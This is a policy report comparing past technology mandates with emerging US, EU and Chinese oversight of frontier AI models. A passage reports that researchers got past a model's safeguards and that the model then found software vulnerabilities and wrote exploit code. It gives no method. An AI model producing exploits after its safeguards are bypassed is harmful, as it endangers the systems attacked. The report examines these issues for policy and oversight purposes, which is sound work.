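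The dentist should get an A if one company supplies both the phone number and the outgoing service. But many businesses get their numbers from one company and place calls through another, which may not be able to confirm their right to the number. Others buy service from a reseller, so the carrier that signs the call knows the reseller but not the business. In both situations, a legitimate business may get a lower grade from an honest carrier than from a careless one that gives everybody an A.

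### Signatures that disappear

The signature travels in the messages that set up an internet call, and older phone networks cannot carry it. If a call crosses even one older network, the signature is lost, even if the first and last carriers both have modern equipment. If nine in ten networks could carry signatures, a call that crossed four networks chosen at random would arrive signed about 66 percent of the time.

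Calls between large carriers are much more likely to be signed. TNS (2025), which sells call-analysis services, found that 84 percent of traffic between seven leading providers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025. The share of signed calls across the wider network is lower but has risen quickly. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) put the share of calls arriving signed at 42.3 percent, about 12 points below the August figure.

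Even so, more than five years after the main deadline, about 45 percent of calls in the TransNexus data still arrive without a signature. The carrier delivering a call can't simply block it for being unsigned, because legitimate calls lose their signatures too. A missing signature will be a useful warning only when nearly all legitimate calls arrive with one.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* raises the suspicion that some providers deliberately route calls through older networks to remove the evidence that they signed them. PolicyRisk's *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks* describes a 2025 proposal to extend authentication to those networks. One method under consideration would send the signature separately over the internet to rejoin the call at the other end. In May 2026 the FCC also proposed requiring carriers to refuse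 unsigned calls that reach them over internet-based connections.

### Certificates and the body behind them

The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which the phone industry runs, sets the policies for signing. The company iconectiv administers them and had approved 11 certification authorities as of April 2026. To join, a phone company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code and a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. It then receives a token, which it presents to a certification authority to get a certificate. Certificates expire, so a company that loses its token can't keep signing indefinitely.

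Phone companies also pay for the scheme. STI-GA (2026) sets annual fees at about $27 per million dollars of reported revenue, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500. Companies with revenue below about $17 million pay the minimum, so the very smallest pay more in proportion to their size. But $450 is small compared with the cost of staff and equipment.

More than 1,900 companies belonged by the end of 2025. Over 550 had joined that year, most of them between June and September, as a new rule approached. Before the rule, companies could let a vendor sign calls with the vendor's certificate. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) explains that since 18 September 2025 a company with a duty to sign must use its own certificate, even if a vendor does the technical work. The signatures are now more useful because they identify the company responsible for the grade.

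The scheme also depends on the government's computers. During the federal shutdown of 2025, iconectiv couldn't check applicants against FCC databases, so new companies had to wait until the government reopened.

The scheme punishes unpaid fees more reliably than false grades. In 2025 iconectiv revoked the tokens of 99 companies that hadn't paid and 99 that hadn't supplied their revenue data, and later reinstated 60 of them. But STI-GA told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason. It said companies facing complaints about false grades had corrected the problem, in some cases after losing their tokens. To the FCC's knowledge, STI-GA has also never suspended or removed a certification authority.

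A false grade is harder to prove than an unpaid bill because it requires evidence of what a carrier knew about its customer. The FCC nevertheless thinks the governing body relies on an overly formal complaint process and may be too forgiving. In 2020 the FCC saw no need to intervene in the scheme's governance, but in May 2026 it proposed requiring the body to vet applicants, collect evidence from the companies that analyse calls, and report on its enforcement every quarter.

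### Removal from the database

The database holds over 11,000 filings, many more than the number of companies with tokens, partly because it includes resellers and companies with older networks. Companies must keep their plans against illegal robocalls up to date and cooperate with tracebacks, in which an industry group traces a suspicious call from carrier to carrier back to its source.

When the FCC removes a company's filing, it relies on other carriers to block that company's calls, and it has to make sure they do. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) cites a fine the agency proposed in April 2026 against Voxbeam Telecommunications for carrying calls from an unlisted foreign provider.

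The largest round of removals came after the FCC expanded the required filing in January 2024 and set a deadline of 26 February. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the agency ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. It removed 185 of them on 6 August 2025 and another 1,203 on 25 August, about 58 percent in total, and told other carriers to stop accepting the second group's calls by 27 August. The 14 companies that the FCC (2026) removed on 2 September had also failed to respond or make meaningful corrections.

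The FCC removed the companies in August 2025 for missing plans and incomplete information. It noted that they had also carried suspected illegal robocalls, but it didn't use that as the legal ground. Some filings in earlier cases were plainly inadequate. One company had uploaded a tax document instead of a plan.

Acting on a company's conduct takes longer. In 2025 investigators traced robocalls impersonating Walmart to a company called SK Teleco, which didn't respond to their requests for information. The FCC (2026) sent a formal notice on 2 December 2025 but didn't remove SK Teleco until 12 June 2026, more than six months later. Carriers connected directly to it then had 30 days to begin blocking its calls, although they could choose to start within 48 hours.

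A paperwork test can quickly remove careless or inactive companies, but a fraudulent company can file a convincing plan. The number of removals probably overstates the effect on illegal calls. When the STI-GA compared the FCC's list of more than 2,000 companies with deficient filings against its own members, it found only 52 possible matches, and seven companies had lost their tokens by the end of 2025. Most of the removed companies had apparently never held a token for signing calls. The conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analysed. If that sample is typical, removing those 25 would do more good than removing a thousand companies that carry little traffic.

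Removed companies can also come back. They need the FCC's consent to file again, but the FCC suspects that some people keep "dummy" filings in reserve so that a removed operator can quickly resume business under another name. In July 2026 it proposed letting staff withhold suspicious filings before they appear in the database. It also asked whether companies should have to provide a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to cover fines. The bank's checks could help screen out shell companies, but the requirement would also add costs for honest newcomers, especially if the FCC exempted companies with three years in business, as it has suggested it might.

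Removing companies quickly risks mistakes, and removing a company also disconnects its customers. The FCC has provisionally reinstated 35 companies on condition that they correct their filings. The STI-GA took longer to revoke tokens because some companies on the FCC's list had merged or had another valid filing under an affiliate's name.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves which company vouched for a call, but that company may have been wrong or lying about its customer. Even an accurate A rating doesn't show that the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a phone number has the right to use it, so a carrier can correctly give an A to a call meant to steal money.

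In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls with an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice and a spoofed number. Lingo Telecom had put genuine signatures with false A grades on 3,978 of these calls, relying on its customer's statement that it was entitled to use the numbers. CyberScoop's *FCC removes 1,200 voice providers from telephone networks in major robocall crackdown* (2025) reports that Lingo received a $1 million fine.

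Wrong grades are common. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. TNS found that some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57 percent of theirs. Those grades were all wrong, because no customer can have the right to use an invalid number. In August 2026, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71 percent of those signed calls an A, according to TransNexus.

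One reason may be that carriers earn money from the calls they would have to question. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, made this argument to the FCC. Numeracle has a stake in the argument because it sells an alternative to trusting carriers, but carriers do have the conflict of interest it describes.

The grades still provide some information. Robocalls made up 3.2 percent of calls in the August data, so a call with an A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, and a call with a C was more than twice as likely. But so many calls got an A that they account for about two fifths of all graded robocalls, by the figures in the table. If a carrier blocked every call with a C, it would stop fewer than half of the graded robocalls, and 92 percent of the calls it blocked would not be robocalls.

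The number of robocalls has fallen but remains very high. Briefly's *Robocalls increase, reversing trend* (2025) reports 3.8 billion robocalls in November 2025, 18 percent fewer than a year earlier but more than in October. Monthly totals began falling in the spring, before the mass removals of August, so the removals can't explain the whole decline. The November count includes legal calls, though most were scams and telemarketing.

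In 2022 the FCC reported to Congress that STIR/SHAKEN was effective as designed, but that its benefits depended on companies applying it properly. Its most dependable benefit is probably faster tracebacks, because an intact signature identifies the company that signed the call and investigators don't have to question every carrier along the route. A signed label on AI-generated content could similarly identify who vouched for it, but wouldn't show that the content was true.

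### Emergency calls over the internet

In the early 2000s, many people replaced their home phones with cheaper internet services from companies such as Vonage. These services didn't always connect 911 calls to the right emergency centre, and some went to an office line that nobody answered. In February 2005, a Houston teenager couldn't reach 911 through Vonage after intruders shot her parents.

In May 2005 the FCC ordered internet phone companies whose customers could call ordinary phones and receive calls from them to connect to the emergency system. Each 911 call had to reach the local emergency centre with a callback number and the customer's registered address. An internet phone works wherever its owner plugs it in, so companies had to collect an address from each customer and provide an easy way to update it. They had until 28 November 2005, 120 days after the order took effect.

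Several companies challenged the deadline in *Nuvio v. FCC*. They argued that it was unrealistic, particularly for customers who moved around or had numbers from another region, and that mobile carriers had received much more time. They also needed access to 911 equipment controlled by local phone companies, and the FCC hadn't required those competitors to provide it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the order in December 2006, finding that the FCC had reasonably weighed the difficulties against the danger to the public. Judge Brett Kavanaugh added that the agency could have banned sales of the service until companies provided adequate 911 connections.

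The companies' practical objections had some merit, and Vonage missed the deadline for most of its customers. In response, the FCC let companies that weren't ready keep their existing customers, but expected them to stop marketing the service and accepting new customers in areas where they couldn't properly connect 911 calls. This put pressure on the companies without leaving existing customers with no phone. In 2008 Congress gave internet phone companies a right of access to the 911 equipment they needed. The original order should arguably have secured that access before setting such a short deadline.

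The order probably succeeded faster than STIR/SHAKEN because the emergency system already existed and each company's customers were safer as soon as that company connected, whether or not others joined. It was also easy to test whether a 911 call reached the right place.

### Built-in access for investigators

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires phone companies to build their networks so that investigators with legal authority can intercept calls and obtain call records. Police had feared that digital networks would make wiretaps impossible. Each company has its own interception equipment, but industry standards set a common format for delivering the results, and a company that follows them is treated as meeting the law's technical requirements. The law doesn't require approval before a company starts operating. Courts can order a company to comply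 and fine it up to $10,000 a day.

Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. The law also bars investigators from dictating the design of a network. In 2005 the FCC extended the requirements to broadband providers and many internet phone companies, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 2006.

Security experts had long warned that equipment built for lawful interception could also help spies. In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several large US phone companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said in November that the hackers had copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests, stolen customers' call records, and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

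That last category is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it can reveal which of its agents the US government is watching. The hackers also took information from other parts of the networks, so CALEA didn't cause all the damage. But by requiring every company to build a way to intercept calls, the law created a similar target in each network. A monitoring system that gathered sensitive records from several AI developers could be an even more attractive target, because one intrusion might expose every developer's records.

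CALEA requires companies to ensure that interceptions on their premises happen only with legal authority and the involvement of a company employee. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that this provision also requires companies to protect their networks from unlawful access and interception. It also proposed that they prepare cybersecurity plans and certify them every year.

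On 20 November 2025, under new leadership, the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority said that the ruling had misread the law and that phone companies had already agreed to improve their security voluntarily. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary promises were no substitute for enforceable duties. The majority's legal argument was plausible, because the provision is mainly about interceptions on a company's premises. But the decision left companies with a detailed legal duty to build access for investigators and a much narrower duty to keep intruders out.

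## Why have some of these mandates failed?

eCall, ADS-B and call authentication all took effect, though sometimes late and with gaps. Several other mandates collapsed before companies had to comply. American and European rules for cars that warn one another by radio failed largely because the industry was split between two incompatible standards. An American rule for digital televisions failed because the regulator had no authority to make it. A Chinese rule for Wi-Fi equipment failed because foreign companies would have had to get the technology from Chinese competitors.

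### A radio in every new car

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio (V2V) can detect a car approaching from behind a building, which cameras and radar can't do. Each car broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking to other cars, with a range of at least 300 metres. In January 2017 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed requiring V2V in all new cars and other light vehicles. Under the proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), cars would sign their messages digitally, much as phone companies sign calls, and report suspicious messages to a common security system. Messages could not include the owner's name or the vehicle identification number.

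Because of the network effect, NHTSA doubted that V2V would ever spread without a mandate, so it rejected a milder standard that would have applied only to cars whose makers chose to install the radios.

NHTSA estimated that in 2051, thirty years after the rule was due to start, V2V would prevent 425,000 to 595,000 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives. It valued these benefits at $53 billion to $71 billion, more than ten times that year's cost of $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion. The cost worked out to $135 to $301 per new vehicle, depending mainly on whether each vehicle needed one radio or two. NHTSA expected total benefits to overtake total costs between 2029 and 2032.

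For those figures, NHTSA assumed that carmakers would voluntarily add two kinds of driver warnings, for crossing traffic and for left turns. The rule required the radios but not the warnings. NHTSA also left out the value of using the same radio frequencies for something else, which it planned to include in its final analysis.

### Two radios and two regulators

In 1999, the FCC had reserved 75 MHz of spectrum in the 5.9 GHz band for such systems. NHTSA based its proposal on DSRC, the relative of Wi-Fi that the FCC had chosen for the band. Mobile phone and chip companies then developed a rival, C-V2X, which uses cellular technology but can also send messages directly between cars. The two systems can't communicate with each other. NHTSA would have accepted a different radio only if it could exchange messages with DSRC, so a carmaker that preferred C-V2X might have had to install both.

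Ground stations bridge a similar gap between the two ADS-B frequencies. Doing the same for cars would have required transmitters along most of the country's roads.

Companies did not generally oppose a mandate. According to NHTSA's later notice in the Federal Register (2023), more than 100 organisations commented, and most supported one. About 350 individuals also commented, and most were worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

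NHTSA had assumed it would issue a final rule in 2019, but it never did. In November 2020 the FCC (2020) opened 45 of the 75 MHz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and required road-safety systems in the remaining 30 MHz to move to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) repeats the agency's reasons: DSRC services had not materialised in 20 years, other technologies could provide many of the same safety features, and the public would benefit from faster Wi-Fi. The lack of users was a weak reason to end the reservation, because NHTSA had proposed the mandate to solve that problem. But the FCC had already reserved the frequencies for two decades.

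A transport industry group and an association of state highway officials challenged the FCC's decision in court, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld it in 2022. NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023, citing the new cellular technology and the loss of spectrum. A year later the FCC adopted final technical rules for C-V2X, which permit the system but don't require carmakers to install it.

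NHTSA had authority over cars but not over the frequencies they needed. The FCC's decision can't fully explain the failure, though, because NHTSA had already missed its 2019 date. Politics may also have contributed, since a new administration took office eight days after NHTSA published the proposal and soon ordered agencies to remove two regulations for every one they added.

### What the delay cost

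Supporters regard the delay as a loss of lives. In its *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2020), the US Department of Transportation called the technology "life-saving" and the frequencies critical to the nation. A one-year delay pushes back the whole process of equipping cars by a year, so it eventually loses about one year of the full benefit, or 955 to 1,321 lives in a rough calculation from NHTSA's estimates. Most of those deaths would occur decades later, because cars are replaced slowly and the early benefits would have been small.

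That calculation probably overstates the loss. If automatic braking or better sensors prevent some of the same crashes, V2V has fewer left to prevent, although NHTSA chose its two kinds of warning because they address crashes that onboard sensors handle poorly. A DSRC mandate could also have left millions of cars with an outdated radio, as happened with eCall and 2G.

### Europe's veto

In March 2019, the European Commission adopted rules for connected vehicles that were also based on the relative of Wi-Fi. They were closer to the milder option that NHTSA had rejected, since they set specifications for equipment that companies chose to deploy. The rules were a delegated act, which is a detailed measure under an existing law. The Council, which represents member states' governments, can veto such acts.

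The car industry was divided. Eurosmart, a digital security trade association, listed Volkswagen and Toyota among the supporters and BMW and Deutsche Telekom among the opponents. The GSMA represents mobile operators, which stood to gain from the cellular alternative. It told members of the European Parliament that only one carmaker in Europe planned to put the Wi-Fi-based system in a model by 2020.

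Some governments also objected to how the Commission had made the rules. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint comments by Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain* (2019), the three countries complained that the Commission had adopted its impact assessment on the same day as the rules, although the law required the assessment first. They also complained that it had refused to give national experts the full draft or let them photograph the parts it showed on a screen. The rules put the Commission in charge of the system's security certificates and let it adopt emergency measures. The three countries doubted that it could give itself these powers, and questioned whether it could choose between competing technologies without new legislation. Agence Europe's *Council of EU's Legal Service has doubts about deployment* reported that the Council's lawyers had doubts about the choice of technology and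 the scope of the rules.

The Council of the European Union's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019) records that, as of 26 June, seven countries intended to object to the rules. By 4 July there were 21, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019), and the Council formally vetoed the rules on 8 July. The transport commissioner, Violeta Bulc, responded that the rules were needed immediately for road safety.

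### A television rule without legal authority

The broadcast flag was meant to protect copyright rather than safety, but it also depended on competing manufacturers obeying a common signal. In November 2003 the FCC ordered that any device made from 1 July 2005 that could receive digital television had to recognise a marker in the broadcast and prevent viewers from redistributing marked programmes. Film studios and broadcasters had warned that without protection they would move their most valuable programmes to pay television. The FCC conceded that mass copying over the internet was not imminent.

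Nine groups representing libraries and consumers challenged the order. One library helped a university lecturer put short clips of a Spanish-language show online for a distance-learning course, and the flag would probably have blocked that lawful use. On 6 May 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the groups in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005).

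No statute specifically allowed the FCC to make the rule, so the agency relied on its "ancillary" authority to regulate communication by wire or radio where doing so reasonably helps it carry out duties that Congress has given it. But the flag only restricted what a device could do with a programme after receiving it. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the judges reasoned that no communication was taking place by then, so the rule fell outside the FCC's ancillary authority.

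The FCC pointed out that the statute's definition of radio communication includes receiving equipment. The court answered that the definition covers such equipment only while it is taking part in a transmission. Congress had passed a specific law in 1962 to make televisions receive more channels, which suggested that the FCC had no general power over their design. The agency admitted that it had never claimed such power over what equipment does after reception. One of its commissioners, Kathleen Abernathy, had supported the order but doubted that the FCC could issue it without Congress.

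The judges did not decide whether the flag was good policy or conflicted with copyright law. Congress could have revived it by passing a statute but never did, and the FCC deleted the rules in 2011. The FCC lost even though courts at the time often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so an agency that tries to stretch an old statute to cover a new technology now has even less chance of success.

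### China's Wi-Fi standard

In May 2003 China issued two security standards for wireless networks and made them compulsory from 1 December, according to a timeline from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Equipment would have to use a Chinese encryption system called WAPI. The Consortium Standards Bulletin reports that China called WEP, the encryption then built into Wi-Fi, inadequate. That criticism was correct, because researchers had shown in 2001 how to break WEP. But engineers outside China were already working on a replacement and approved a much stronger international standard in June 2004.

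China delayed its deadline to 1 June 2004. In December 2003 it published a list of Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers would have to work with. Cromer explains in *China's WAPI Policy* that only these companies could supply the WAPI technology. Cromer counts two dozen, while another count gives eleven. A foreign manufacturer would have had to negotiate a licence with a possible competitor, which could charge a high price or demand valuable technology in return.

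Intel announced in March 2004 that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. That month, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative sent a joint letter of protest. China backed down at a meeting in April. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and take part in international work on wireless encryption.

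WAPI later returned in a milder form. From about 2009, Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Manufacturers had to add the Chinese system but could keep the international one.

### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory rules about product characteristics. Governments must base such rules on international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as security. They must also avoid restricting trade more than the aim requires. If a proposed rule departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, they must notify other members early enough to allow comments. China never notified other members of WAPI, but the United States did notify them of its V2V proposal, which appears in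 the records of TBT WTO Indonesia.

Cromer argues that WAPI broke the agreement because Wi-Fi was already an international standard. To win on that point, a complaining country would have had to prove that Wi-Fi was secure enough for China's purposes, which would have been hard while WEP was widely used.

The argument about licensing is stronger, because it holds even if China was right about encryption. China could have licensed WAPI directly to every manufacturer on the same terms. Requiring foreign companies to go through Chinese competitors had no obvious security benefit. It also probably violated a separate WTO rule that governments must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products. No WTO panel ruled on these arguments, because China suspended the requirement first.

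The agreement on technical barriers applies to goods. An AI model that customers use over the internet would more likely count as a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement with less detailed rules on technical standards.

### What the successful mandates had

The table compares these cases with four mandates that took effect. "Equal access" means that any company could obtain the technology without a competitor's permission.

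| Case | Agreed standard | Clear legal authority | Equal access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V in the US | No, two incompatible radios | Divided between two agencies | Yes | NHTSA withdrew it in 2023 |
| EU connected-vehicle rules | No, same dispute | Disputed | Yes | Council vetoed them in 2019 |
| Broadcast flag | Partly; the FCC was still settling how to approve protection technologies | No | Unclear | Court overturned it in 2005 |
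| WAPI | No, it conflicted with Wi-Fi | Yes in China, doubtful under trade law | No | China suspended it in 2004 |
| eCall | Yes | Yes, a 2015 regulation | Yes | In force since 2018 |
| ADS-B Out | Yes, with two linked frequencies | Yes | Yes | In force since 2020 |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Yes, for internet-based calls | Yes, a 2019 statute | Mostly | In force since 2021 |
| Electric-car monitoring in China | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force since 2017 |

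The most useful comparison is between China's mandates for electric-car monitoring and for WAPI, its Wi-Fi security standard. Both made a national standard a condition of selling in China, but foreign carmakers joined the monitoring system while Intel prepared to stop selling its Wi-Fi chips there. A carmaker could build its own platform from a published data format, but a chipmaker needed a licence from a potential rival. WAPI would also have replaced an international system that companies already used worldwide, whereas no such system was established for monitoring electric cars.

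The FCC had a statute behind call authentication but none behind the broadcast flag, and only call authentication survived.

### How far the comparison goes

Eight cases can't establish a general rule, especially when the failures differ so much. Someone who already knows which mandates failed can easily find a condition that each one lacked. The two connected-vehicle cases also aren't independent of each other, because they involved the same dispute between the same industries.

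Europe's GSM mandate is an exception. It worked even though Europe reserved frequencies in 1987, before engineers had finished the detailed specifications. By then governments and phone companies had committed to developing one system, which may matter more than having finished specifications. Meeting all three conditions also doesn't guarantee success, since the television white-space databases met them and still attracted few customers.

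Although few cases concern legal authority, one clear ruling is enough to show that a court can overturn an unauthorised rule. A legislature can prevent this by authorising the rule in a statute. It can also require equal access, but it can't easily make an industry agree on a standard. Waiting for agreement is also risky, since the FCC gave most of the V2V frequencies to other users while carmakers and regulators were still deciding.

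## Who can hold back a frontier AI model today, and on what conditions?

No US statute requires a developer to get government approval before it releases a frontier model. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Several US states also require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to restrict or withdraw models. China requires companies to file many public chatbots with the authorities before launch.

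### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

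The order also set up a voluntary shared safety system. In a new clearinghouse, the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, so each member's discoveries can protect the others.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also noted that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it. Storing model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, as the wiretapping equipment in US phone networks did.

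### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

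The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, that approval did not protect the model from recall three days later.

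Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against diverting exports to foreign military intelligence.

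Both grounds are open to challenge. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The FCC lost the broadcast flag case after stretching an old statute in a similar way. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, but Commerce soon withdrew the controls, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

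Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

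Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick's letter allows Commerce to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

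In its own announcement, Anthropic went further and promised to join the vulnerability clearinghouse. The full terms of its commitments to the government are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving the clearinghouse would break them. If it would, the US government has already made one company's access to foreign customers depend on belonging to a shared safety system.

### From a private request to a public accord

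On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for a limited launch and knew who the partners were. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI apparently never received a formal order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether it is complying, and other companies can't check whether officials treat everyone alike.

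Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a series of AI security failures. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

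The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board-level review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord doesn't create a shared safety system, because each company hires its own auditor and runs its own controls.

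### Is this already a licensing system?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now in effect licenses frontier AI models. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence. But the administration has decided what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them, and companies know what could happen if they refuse. Conner fears that a president could use these powers to reward allies. For example, officials could secretly name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's.

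The dispute with Anthropic makes that fear more credible. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and had tried to designate it a supply chain risk. In September, after the controls ended, Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

The administration says the framework is voluntary and the export controls responded to a specific danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the letter came from the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed it and said the law didn't require them to. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward,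 Kessler said companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

"Licensing" fits the OpenAI case better than the Anthropic one. Officials decided when OpenAI could launch GPT-5.6 to the public, much as a licensing authority would. Anthropic had already launched its models lawfully when Commerce intervened, so the June letter worked more like a product recall. Neither company had the main protections of an ordinary permit, which are published criteria and a practical route to court.

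### What the FRONTIER Act would change

A bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below, and the financial thresholds apply to the previous 36 months.

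| Tier | Who belongs | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of deployment; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
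| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

Registration resembles a market-access condition because a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement would cover only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. The specific penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.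 Phone companies must refuse calls from an unlisted provider, but cloud companies and customers could keep dealing with an unregistered developer.

An independent verification organization would be a private assessor with a government licence. To get the licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed testing methods for approval. It would then judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have to give the assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the assessor would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

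The assessor couldn't veto a release. A developer would break the law by withholding records or failing to respond to a report, but not by receiving a bad one. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Developers would choose their own assessors, which would give assessors a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

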